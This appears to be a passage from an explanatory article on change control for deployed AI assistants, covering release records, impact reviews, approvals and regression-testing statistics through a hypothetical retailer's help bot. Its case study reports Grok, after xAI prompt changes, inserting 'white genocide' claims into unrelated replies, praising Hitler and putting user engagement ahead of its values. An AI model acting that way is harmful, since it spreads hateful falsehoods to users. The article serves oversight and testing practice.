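# Change control for deployed AI models, prompts and policies

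## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what change control does

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, review, test, approve, release and verify a change to a live system, and to reverse it if necessary. Administrators of ordinary computer systems have worked this way for decades. In an AI product, the procedure has to cover more than the model, because other parts of the system also shape what users see. The operator, the company that runs the product, keeps adjusting the model and these other parts after launch. Many of these adjustments are configuration changes, which alter settings, prompts, thresholds, routes or defaults but leave the program code and the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) unchanged.

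### One request, followed through the system

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model that the retailer rents from an outside provider, and it handles about 10,000 requests a day. A customer writes that the kettle she bought five weeks ago has started to leak, and asks whether she can return it.

Her message first goes through a route, the rule or path that determines which model, server and checks handle a request. This retailer's route sends short questions to a small, cheap model and longer ones to a larger model. If an engineer moves the cut-off, a different model could answer the kettle question, and the web page would look the same.

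Next comes a safety classifier, a separate model or rule set that flags or blocks inputs or outputs. This one scores the message for abuse and for attempts to make the assistant ignore its instructions. A classifier can have its own release schedule. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform on which engineers deploy a new classifier version alongside the old one instead of overwriting it. They can release signatures quickly, but machine-learned detectors need more validation because an update can unexpectedly change what they flag.

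The software then assembles the text for the model. It puts the system prompt first, before the user's message. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions on such things as tone and what the assistant may promise. A search step adds passages from the retailer's files, here the returns policy. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, stress that this retrieval step and the model's writing fail independently, so a fluent answer can rest on the wrong passage. Because the assistant draws on the retailer's files, an employee in the returns department who edits the policy page also changes the assistant's answers, perhaps without knowing that the assistant uses the page.

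All this text goes to the model, together with the default settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. Reasoning effort, a setting on many current models, controls how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. A second classifier checks the draft answer. The customer then reads that the usual 30-day return window has passed, but that the shop will replace the kettle because faulty goods are an exception, and that she should stop using it in the meantime.

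The content policy is the set of written rules on what the assistant may do. It is not on this path, and it affects behaviour only so far as prompts, training data and classifiers carry it out. The retailer can rewrite the policy and see no difference in behaviour until somebody edits a prompt. Editing a prompt can also put the assistant in breach of an unchanged policy.

Any of these parts can change while the others and the product's name stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into a model layer, a system layer (including prompts, classifiers, retrieval and routing) and a surface layer, which covers matters such as differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface. Assistants that also take actions, such as issuing refunds, have more parts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey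 of 355 papers, treats such an agent as a software system whose behaviour depends on programs, configurations and tool interfaces together, so changing any of them can disturb behaviour that the developers had already accepted.

### Snapshots, aliases and the release record

So many parts of a deployed assistant can change that "the assistant" is too vague a name for what somebody tested and approved. The model alone can go by two kinds of name. A snapshot is one fixed model version, usually with a date in its identifier, while an alias is a name whose underlying version can change. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has used that name for several versions. Anthropic and Google also document aliases whose underlying versions change. An operator who calls an alias gets each improvement without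 any work but doesn't control when the model changes.

A release record lists the exact versions that make up one approved release. For the retailer's assistant it might look like this (every entry is invented):

```
release            support-assistant 118
approved           2 October 2026, with names of approvers
models             large-2026-08-14, small-2026-06-30
route              rules v9
system prompt      v41, fingerprint 7c1e09
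retrieved files    help pages as of 1 October 2026
default settings   temperature 0.3, reasoning effort low
input classifier   v12, blocks at 0.80
output classifier  v7, blocks at 0.65
content policy     v5
previous release   117 (kept for rollback)
```

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the prompt's text. In practice, changing a single character changes the code, so an engineer can check whether the running prompt matches the approved one by comparing their codes, without reading either prompt.

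The idea is older than language models. A guide to security-focused configuration management from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2011) has system owners divide a system into "configuration items", each with an unambiguous identifier, version numbers and enough data for someone to rebuild it from scratch. Rebuilding is also a good test of a release record. A colleague with only the record above and access to the stored versions could reconstruct release 118. If the models line held an alias, she could not, because the alias might point to one model in October and another in December.

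### The stages, and where they come from

Change control takes a proposed change through seven stages. The right-hand column gives each stage's nearest counterpart in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, where "CM" stands for configuration management.

| Stage | What happens | Nearest NIST control |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone writes down the exact change and the reason for it | CM-3 |
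| Impact review | Reviewers work out what the change could affect and how much testing it needs | CM-4 |
| Test | Engineers try the new version away from users and compare it with the old | CM-3(2), CM-4(1) |
| Approval | People with the authority to do so accept or reject the change, and record why | CM-3 |
| Staged release | The operator serves the new version to a small share of traffic before the rest | None |
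| Verification | Staff check that the approved version is the one running and that the safeguards still work | CM-4(2), CM-3(7) |
| Rollback | If the change does harm, the operator returns live traffic to the previous version | CM-2(3) |

The fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, dates from September 2020. CM-3, "Configuration Change Control", gives an organisation seven duties. It must decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change and approve or reject it with explicit regard to the impact analysis, document the decision, and implement approved changes. It must also keep the records for a set period, monitor change control activities, and coordinate them through a designated body, often a Configuration Control Board. The single sentence of CM-4, "Impact Analyses", requires the organisation to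 analyse changes for potential security and privacy impacts before implementing them. NIST lists no revision to either control in its minor release of August 2025.

The order of the early stages follows established practice. The Missouri Office of Administration, summarising NIST's guidance, says organisations should propose, review, analyse, test and approve a change before implementing it, then monitor the system against the approved baseline. Keeping a way to reverse a change is also standard. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, a page from the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current wording of CM-2(3), under which organisations retain earlier baseline configurations "to support rollback". Staged release is the exception, because neither CM-3 nor CM-4 mentions exposing a change to part of the traffic first.

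An operator who applies these controls to an AI product has to settle some points that their wording leaves open. CM-3 lets the organisation decide which types of change to control. NIST's discussion of the control includes configuration settings among them, but an operator who thinks only of program code when listing them can follow every later step and never review a prompt. The note to CM-4(2), the check after a change, explains implementation as "installing changed code", so a literal reader could conclude that a new system prompt needs no such check. CM-4 also covers only security and privacy. An assistant that starts leaving the safety warning out of its answer about the kettle has become worse, but the problem is not clearly one of security or privacy.

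NIST has begun to close that last gap. In January 2026 it issued a draft outline of how its controls apply to predictive AI, meaning systems that score or forecast, such as software that ranks job applicants. NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior" and expands the impact analysis to include model behaviour and overall risk. It also adds model configuration and data pipelines to the baseline. The outline is draft text for a workshop and does not cover chatbots. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists an overlay for generative models among its proposed use cases and shows no draft later than the January outline. The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order. For now, chatbot operators have to work out how CM-3 and CM-4 apply to their systems.

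### Why AI systems strain the procedure

Badagi and colleagues contrast testing an online checkout with testing an AI application. The checkout test places an order and looks for it in the database, and one run is enough because the result will be the same tomorrow. In an AI application, the same prompt sent twice to the same model may produce different outputs. Even a whole evaluation can return different scores on different days when nothing has changed. A tester who runs the old and new prompts once each and sees a difference therefore doesn't yet know whether the edit caused it. The test stage needs repeated runs and some statistics.

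Another difficulty is that a system prompt accompanies every request, whereas an ordinary setting affects only the parts of the program that read it. A line written for delivery questions can therefore also affect answers about refund disputes and dangerous products. Models are also sensitive to phrasing and order, so a small edit can produce a different kind of answer. Badagi and colleagues use illustrative figures to describe a prompt edit that improves accuracy on 90% of cases and makes the other 10% worse. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, reports a similar pattern from Microsoft's work on Azure Copilot, the assistant in its cloud service, where releases rarely gave a clear signal that they were working or broken. A change to the model or the prompt might improve some responses and worsen others, so the team had to measure across many users' experiences before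 deciding whether to fix or roll back. Both accounts are practitioners' descriptions of their field, and neither is a controlled comparison with conventional software, which also has unreliable tests and far-reaching settings. The difference between AI systems and conventional software is probably one of degree, though a large one.

Ordinary monitoring tools also miss bad answers. They detect crashes, timeouts and error codes, which conventional software often produces when it breaks. An assistant that misstates the returns policy still responds on time, in good English, and with a success code. Verification and rollback both depend on somebody noticing a fault, so the operator has to check the content of the answers.

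Some changes never enter the change control procedure because the operator did not make them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes hosted models as changing continuously through provider updates, without explicit version changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing AI agents, argues that traditional change control would miss a provider's release because it is not a change event inside the customer's organisation. The framework requires the operator to suspend the affected agent at once, discard the old performance baseline, test again, and reinstate the agent only if it passes. It allows no waivers for agents in its Tiers 1 and 2. For a shop's help desk, that would mean an outage whenever the provider released a model. The shop could get much of the same protection with less disruption by calling a fixed snapshot and treating the move to the next one as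 a proposal like any other. This works only as long as the provider keeps the old snapshot available.

### A one-line change

Suppose the retailer's managers find the assistant long-winded, and one of them proposes adding a line to the end of the system prompt: "Keep answers short, two or three sentences at most." She expects customers to like shorter answers, which also cost less to generate. In the draft record for release 119, the system prompt moves from v41 to v42 and has a new fingerprint. The models, route, classifiers, settings, help pages and content policy are the same as in release 118.

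The customer with the leaking kettle was previously told that the return window has passed, that faulty goods are an exception, and that she should stop using the kettle. Under v42 the model might cut only the pleasantries and keep all three points. It might also keep the return window but drop the exception, and she would then read the answer as a refusal and give up a replacement that the shop owes her. Or it might leave out the warning. Every sentence in these shorter answers would be true, so the output classifier would be unlikely to block any of them, and the manager's figures for answer length and cost would improve in all three cases.

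## Reviewing a proposed change: what it could affect and who may approve it

The manager's new line would probably pass a casual review because it is a single sentence with no code, and few people will argue for longer answers. An impact review is useful here mainly because it makes someone consider leaking kettles when everyone else is thinking about length.

### An impact review of the one-line change

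The retailer's staff fill in the review from top to bottom because later entries depend on earlier ones. All the details are fictional.

| Step | Entry for system prompt v42 |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | A typical answer falls from about 90 words to 50. Customers get the same facts about returns, refunds and safety as under v41. |
| Dependent parts | Both models; the output classifier, which engineers tuned on longer answers; support staff who take over difficult chats |
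| Worst plausible harm | A customer keeps using a dangerous appliance because the answer left out the warning |
| Risk class | Normal change, high risk |
| Tests | The full regression suite on both models, plus 60 questions about faulty or dangerous goods, each asked repeatedly under v41 and v42 |
| Approver | The head of product safety, after a second prompt engineer has reviewed the wording |
| Rollback condition | Staff find a live answer about a dangerous product that lacks the warning. The engineer on duty then returns all traffic to release 118 without asking anyone. |

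An answer that omits the safety warning is shorter, so it meets the 50-word goal. It breaks only the promise that customers will get the same facts, and testers can check that promise only if someone has written it down.

To find the dependent parts, a reviewer can check whether each line of the record for release 118 relies on the prompt or on the answers it produces. The record won't list everything the change could affect, such as support staff, who may have to start supplying facts that the assistant used to give. The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), part of the US tax agency's internal manual, requires every change request to identify the affected items, baselines, systems, services and dependencies. Staff must also assess operational, technical, security and business impacts. That is broader than NIST's CM-4, and a missing kettle warning would easily count as a business impact.

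A reviewer can estimate the worst plausible harm with simple arithmetic. Suppose one question in 200 concerns a faulty or dangerous product, which is 50 questions a day at 10,000 requests. If v42 drops the warning from a tenth of those answers, five customers a day go without it. That is 0.05% of all answers, too few to noticeably change an average satisfaction score, but it adds up to 70 people over two weeks.

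The reviewer rates the risk of a change by how bad the harm would be, how soon staff would notice it and whether they could undo it, regardless of the length of the edit. All three count against v42, since going back to v41 can't undo a shock that a customer has already had from the kettle.

The risk class then determines the tests, and fixing them in advance keeps the proposer from negotiating weaker ones. At this retailer, a low-risk change needs a short set of checks on one model. A high-risk change needs extra test cases aimed at the named harm and the full regression suite, a saved set of test cases that engineers run on the old and new versions to find what has got worse. The risk class also determines the approver. For a high-risk change, the retailer wants an approver who knows about the harm, here someone from product safety rather than the department that pays for the model.

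The rollback condition is deliberately sensitive. Model outputs vary from run to run, so v41 may also have dropped the warning occasionally, and the retailer will sometimes roll back v42 for a fault it didn't cause. When that happens, the long answers continue for a few more days. Writing the condition before release also settles who may act, so the engineer on duty doesn't have to look for the manager.

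### Standard, normal and emergency changes

The term "normal change" comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. The IRS uses ITIL's three classes of change, and its definitions are typical.

A standard change is a low-risk change that an authority has approved in advance, provided that staff follow a set recipe. For example, the retailer might let staff update the last posting date before Christmas in a fixed sentence of the system prompt each year without asking again, as long as they alter only the date and an automatic check confirms it. The recipe has to describe what the edit can do. "Any one-line prompt edit" would be a bad recipe because v42 would fit it.

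A normal change is assessed and authorised before anyone implements it. An emergency change takes a faster path, which the IRS allows only for resolving or mitigating incidents in its two highest priority levels or for preventing serious disruption. Staff assess what they can before implementing the change and complete the assessment later. They may also record the change afterwards, but must do so as soon as practicable and link it to the incident. Someone must still authorise the change under the emergency rules, and a post-implementation review must look for the root cause.

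Under the same policy, staff may not close an emergency change until its review is complete, but the record system automatically closes any change that has waited more than 60 days for review, unless the process owner approves an exception. Together, these rules could let an emergency change close without the review that was supposed to justify it. An AI operator who copies the policy would do better to have the system alert a senior manager on day 60 instead of closing the change.

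If the retailer's assistant starts telling customers that a leaking kettle is safe, the engineer on duty can quickly return to the previous release or add an instruction telling the model to send all questions about appliances to a person. Going back is usually safer because that release has already been tested, whereas the new instruction would be added to every request untested.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes to ordinary software that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Its report, *Implementing technology change*, found that emergencies made up 3–5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. This doesn't show that the emergency process is safe because, as the FCA points out, an incident was often already open, so a further fault might not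 have counted as new. A high share of emergency changes may mean that a firm has many old systems that break, a link the FCA found, or that its normal process is so slow that people avoid it. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google Cloud's DORA research programme on software delivery, recommends making the regular process fast enough to handle emergencies as well.

### Separation of duties

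Separation of duties means that no one can take a change from idea to live system alone. In the IRS's strict version, separate people or roles initiate, assess, authorise, implement and validate each change. For v42, the manager proposes the line, a prompt engineer leads the assessment, the head of product safety approves it, an engineer releases it, and the support team's lead confirms that it did what it should. In an emergency the IRS lets staff combine these jobs, but they must document and justify doing so.

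A shop with three technical staff can't fill five roles. DORA offers a lighter arrangement, in which a colleague on the same team reviews the change and the development platform records who approved it. This still prevents authors from approving their own work, and it works best when software enforces it. The retailer's release tool could compute the fingerprint of each prompt submitted for release and block the prompt unless a second person has approved that exact fingerprint. A written rule alone depends on everyone remembering it, even when they are working in the middle of the night.

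Requirements written specifically for AI are fairly narrow. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, has a control for changes to AI models, including moves to a new version or a different model. A company must document, test and approve each change under its software change control policy before deployment. When it upgrades to a newer version of an outside developer's model, it must also obtain and review the release notes. Assessors can check a sample of change records for evidence of testing and approval.

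However, the control covers the deployed model, and HITRUST says it may not apply to an organisation that has deployed no new model or version in the past 12 months. A company that changed only its system prompt, even every week for a year, could therefore fall outside it. The duty to read release notes also works only if the provider writes them and the customer knows an update has happened. Most firms in the FCA review didn't track changes by their suppliers, and they said suppliers often failed to announce them.

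### Three changes at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that also answers posts on the social network X. In 2025 xAI publicly explained three harmful changes to Grok and did not blame a new model for any of them.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who thought the change would help had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". Users did catch the change because they could read the prompt. But one employee had proposed, approved and released it to a public product, and the first people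 to review it were users, after it was live.

The May case was worse, because by then xAI had a review process for prompt changes. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) records such replies to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. xAI said that the change had "circumvented" its code review, but did not name the person or explain how. Somebody had enough access to put a prompt live without approval, and the review process did not prevent it.

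xAI made three promises in response. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had updated its public instructions to tell the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI blamed a different change, which it made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It said that an update to "an upstream code path", software that runs before the bot, had unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions back into use (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*,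 2025). It described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

xAI's engineers looked for the harmful lines by running ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions and observed what changed. They singled out three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to match the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply as a human would and keep the exchange engaging. Engadget reports that with these lines in place, Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and echoed hateful posts from earlier in a thread. The company removed the deprecated code and restructured the system.

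xAI never called the July update unauthorised, and someone may well have approved it as a code change. But if the instructions arrived "unexpectedly", nobody can have knowingly approved them. An approval covers only what the approver has seen. The second entry of an impact review, the list of dependent parts, is the place to catch this, and a reviewer could have caught it by assembling the complete text that the model would receive and comparing it with the approved version.

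xAI said that it noticed bad responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating, and that the update was live for 16 hours. Counting from 11 p.m., the update ran until about 3 p.m., so at least about three hours passed between noticing the problem and switching the bot off. Engineers can run ablations on a copy while the public bot is off or back on its previous version. A rollback condition written in advance, with a named person free to act on it, might have prevented most of that delay.

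### Whether the published prompts stayed current

xAI did publish its prompts, but the record was incomplete when it mattered most. The programmer Simon Willison looked for the line about offending people who are politically correct. As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted, it appears nowhere in the published history. He attributed the gap to a manual publishing process and suggested that the repository should update automatically with each deployment. The promise in May had been that the public could review every prompt change, and the July instructions reached users without appearing there.

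xAI kept publishing its prompts after that. On 15 July 2025 Willison (2025) linked to more prompt changes that xAI had posted, this time to stop Grok from searching for Musk's opinions when someone asked for its own. In November *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. It listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and other uses, and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

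The evidence for 2026 conflicts. In April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so either xAI's repository had fallen behind by then or he wasn't counting xAI. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing, still showed the repository about a year after its creation, but a repository can stay online without being updated. When xAI released the code of its programming tool Grok Build in 2026, Willison found the system prompt inside, but the code came in a single upload with no history, so readers couldn't see how the prompt had changed. On balance, xAI kept the promise in part, and the repository doesn't prove what Grok is running today.

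Outsiders can't easily verify the promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring. Even a complete set of prompts wouldn't explain all of Grok's behaviour, because it sometimes changed when the prompt reportedly had not. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The outlet suspected further training or other controls on the server. A change in the search results Grok reads could also explain the difference.

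### How much approval helps

The best-known research on the question suggests that requiring more signatures after incidents like these can backfire. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or close to software. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. The report found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. Its explanation is that approvals slow delivery, so teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which fail more often. People who clearly understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

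*Accelerate*, a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim that used surveys from 2014 to 2017, also found that external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery, and had no correlation with the rate of failed changes. The book is quoted in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* by Octopus Deploy, a company that sells deployment software. Forsgren and Humble also wrote the 2019 report, so both findings come from the same research programme, using similar methods.

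Those methods don't support some of DORA's causal language, such as the warning that heavier approval "will make things worse". The survey covered each organisation at only one point in time. It recruited people through mailing lists, social media and contacts, which the researchers accept probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with modern delivery practices. The analysis rests on correlations, and the report notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. The correlation could therefore arise because failures lead organisations to set up approval boards, rather than because the boards cause failures.

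The 2.6 figure partly reflects speed, because two of the four measures DORA uses to group respondents are how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users. A board that meets once a month pushes a team towards the bottom group simply because of its schedule. The groups differ in more than speed, since the bottom group also reported that 46–60% of its changes failed, against 0–15% in the others. DORA's finding about failed changes is the more relevant one for a safety decision, and there it found no evidence of a benefit.

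The FCA review used records of actual changes, and its results were more mixed. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and at some firms they rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate. The regulator questioned how much assurance such boards give. But firms send their hardest changes to boards, so even useful boards would probably see a high incident rate. Staff may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their work, which could help explain the high approval rate. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had fewer incidents from change, as did firms that released smaller changes more often, but these findings are also correlations.

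The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. DORA accepts that no one person should control a change from end to end, and its guidance calls for extra scrutiny of high-risk changes. It objects to distant committees that review every change. The February and May edits at xAI would have failed DORA's lighter standard too, because no colleague approved either of them. A single competent reviewer with the power to reject changes might have stopped both.

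It is harder to decide when approval from a colleague on the same team is enough. DORA counts a change as failed when it degrades the service and someone then has to repair it. That definition captures outages well, but if an assistant stops warning people about kettles, the team's failure rate will not include the change until somebody notices. The case for light approval also depends on fast automatic detection and quick repair. Where detection is poor, or a rollback would not undo the harm, more of the protection has to come before release.

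A teammate may also share the author's blind spot. Two prompt engineers will check whether the new line shortens answers, but perhaps neither knows which products the shop has recalled. In the FCA review, the firms with fewer failed changes used a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand possible impacts. Neither that review nor DORA's survey looked at prompt edits, so the argument for independent review of AI changes is based on reasoning about how those changes fail, not on a measured benefit.

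This is an argument for having one informed outsider review a small share of changes, and hardly one for a monthly committee. For v42, the head of product safety only has to decide whether the shorter reply still tells the customer to stop using the kettle. She can read the old and new answers to the 60 test questions in an afternoon, and she can reject the change.

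## Regression testing: comparing the new version with the old

The 60 questions about dangerous goods cover one harm that the impact review foresaw. But the new line in v42 will accompany every request, so the retailer's engineers also have to check answers that nobody was worried about. They use the regression suite for this.

In conventional software, a single test case that used to pass and now fails usually indicates a bug, and the team fixes it before release. The same rule would block almost every change to a language model, because even good updates get some answers wrong that the old version got right. Engineers therefore have to count the losses, compare them with the gains, and decide how large a loss they can accept and in which areas.

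### What goes into the suite

The retailer's suite has 500 cases in five groups. The numbers and examples are fictional.

| Group | Cases | Example | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 200 | "Can I return shoes I've worn once?" | The answer matches the returns policy |
| Past failures | 80 | A question from Jersey, where the assistant once quoted the mainland delivery price | The price is right |
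| Refusals that must hold | 70 | A request for another customer's address | The assistant declines and reveals nothing |
| Requests that must not be refused | 70 | "What kills the mould in my kettle?" | The answer helps |
| Format checks | 80 | A refund that another program will process | The output has an order number and an amount in the agreed layout |

A test suite needs both requests that the assistant should refuse and requests that it should answer. If it held only the first kind, an assistant that refused everything would get full marks. For this reason, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) treats failing to refuse and refusing needlessly as two halves of one property.

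Test cases that check output format break easily. *Test Before You Deploy* reports an exploratory trial that ran 25 coding and data prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code was fairly consistent across models, but structured output varied more. One model wrapped its output in extra fields, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The retailer's refund program might reject a whole message because of an extra field that a customer would ignore.

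Most core cases come from real conversations. Only one live request in 200 is about a dangerous product, so a random sample of 500 would contain just two or three, and the engineers add more. The suite's overall pass rate then no longer estimates the pass rate that customers see, but the engineers can still use it to compare releases.

The test suite also has to grow. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant whose test bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios in four weeks. The new scenarios came from staff who used the assistant, from builds that had failed, and from prompts written to attack it. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) starts from six kinds of risk and gives each its own tests, including probes for leaked personal data and for biased treatment of different groups. A team that starts from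 a list of risks is more likely to notice when one of them has no tests.

### Grading the answers and repeating the runs

A program can grade test cases for format by checking that the output has the required fields. It can also search an answer for a phrase, although a search for "stop using" would wrongly fail an answer that tells a customer to unplug a kettle and leave it alone. For free text, a team can have another language model grade the answers against written criteria and have people check a sample of the grades. The team should not tell the grader which version wrote an answer.

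One run per case is rarely enough. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and v42 hasn't changed this. If the engineers run each version once, there is a 16% chance that v41 passes and v42 fails (0.8 × 0.2), and the same chance of the reverse. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, because, as Commey notes, hardware arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can still alter the output. *Test Before You Deploy* ran each prompt three to five times and found that responses to the same prompt sometimes passed every check in one run and failed in another.

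Engineers can measure this background variation by running v41 twice and comparing the results. If 8% of cases change between those two runs and 9% change between v41 and v42, the difference is weak evidence that the new line had any effect.

Running each case five times gives a pass rate for that case instead of a single pass or fail. However, 500 cases run five times do not count as 2,500 cases, because the retailer learns a lot about one kettle question from five answers to it, but almost nothing about toasters.

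Repeating test questions helps most when failures are rare. If v42 leaves the warning out of 1% of answers about dangerous goods, asking each of the 60 questions once has a 45% chance of revealing an omission. Asking each question five times raises the chance to about 95%, if the omissions are spread evenly across the questions.

### Counting flips

Both releases answer the same questions, so the engineers can compare them case by case. Suppose they take the majority verdict from each case's five runs and get this result:

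| | v42 passes | v42 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| v41 passes | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| v41 fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 445 | 55 | 500 |

The 25 cases that v41 got right and v42 gets wrong are negative flips, and the 20 that went the other way are positive flips. The net loss is five cases in 500, or 1 percentage point. The negative flip rate is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one gets wrong, here 25 out of 450, or 5.6%. Some authors divide by all the cases, which gives 5% here, so published rates are not always comparable.

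The manager can use the net loss to see whether the assistant has become worse on average, and the flip rate to see how often it now fails on questions it used to handle. It fails on more than one in 20 of those questions.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain the split between negative and positive flips. It leaves out the 455 cases on which the two versions agree, because they don't show which is better. If the new line made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction. In 45 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 turns up about 55% of the time. The textbook formula gives (25 − 20)² ÷ (25 + 20) = 0.56, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test therefore doesn't show a difference between the versions; a significant result would have required a split of about 30 to 15.

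Pairing, or testing both versions on the same questions, makes the comparison more precise. If the engineers had tested v41 on one set of 500 questions and v42 on a different set, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.8 points. With pairing, it is about 2.6 points. They would need roughly twice as many questions in each set to get that precision without pairing.

Published comparisons confirm that an update can raise average accuracy while losing many previously correct answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates to small open-weight models on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. The lowest rate was 2.6%, for school mathematics problems after an update from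 Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The highest was 55.2%, when a new version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model failed 248 of the 449 harder mathematics problems that the old one had solved, although overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Part of that 55.2% may be lucky guesses that were not repeated, because a model that solves few problems has probably guessed some of them. The models were also weak by current standards, ran without a reasoning phase, and answered each question once. The study is good evidence that the average can rise despite many flips, but its rates are not estimates for a current frontier model.

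Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that operators could use to identify live requests that an update had made the model get wrong. On one multiple-choice benchmark, they tested the new model's own confidence. Among questions the old model had got right, the new model was less confident in a newly wrong answer than in a still-correct one in 82–85% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Across all questions the figure fell to 59–63%, and an operator rarely knows whether the old model would have got a live request right. Other signals worked better on harder mathematics and code, but none worked everywhere. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases reported, and the researchers had picked the signals after seeing the results. An operator still has to run both versions on questions with known answers.

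### How many cases are enough

The retailer's 500 cases couldn't settle whether v42 was worse. To plan a better test, the engineers have to decide how small a drop they want to detect and estimate how many cases will flip. For a 3-point drop with 9% of cases flipping (6% negative and 3% positive), the standard approximation is:

```
n = (1.96 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √(0.09 − 0.03²))² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 780 paired cases
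```

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. The same formula gives these sizes for other drops:

| Drop to detect | Cases needed if 9% flip | Cases needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 280 | 630 |
| 3 points | 780 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,060 | 15,700 |

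With 500 cases and 9% flipping, the retailer would detect a true 3-point drop only about 60% of the time. Commey advises keeping 50 to 200 cases so that a team can run them on every change. This is sensible for speed, but with 200 cases a team has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is at least about 6 points. A team could run the small suite on every draft and the large one on the version it intends to release.

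Cost is the usual objection to large suites. Bhardwaj (2026), who proposes a framework for testing AI agents in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs of each scenario. Testing 50 scenarios would then take 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per complex agent run. His own experiments cost about three cents per run ($227 for 7,605 runs). At that price, the retailer could run 500 cases five times on each release for about $150 in total.

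The framework also reduces the number of runs by checking the evidence as it arrives and stopping once it is strong enough, a method known as the sequential probability ratio test. Bhardwaj reports that this cuts runs by 78%. The method corrects for repeated checks, whereas an engineer who keeps checking an ordinary significance test and stops at the first result she likes will make errors more often than the stated 5%. Bhardwaj also claims savings of up to 100% from analysing recordings of earlier runs, but recordings of v41 can't show how v42 will answer, so someone still has to run the new version. Bhardwaj is an independent researcher, and all these figures come from his evaluation of his own tool.

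### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

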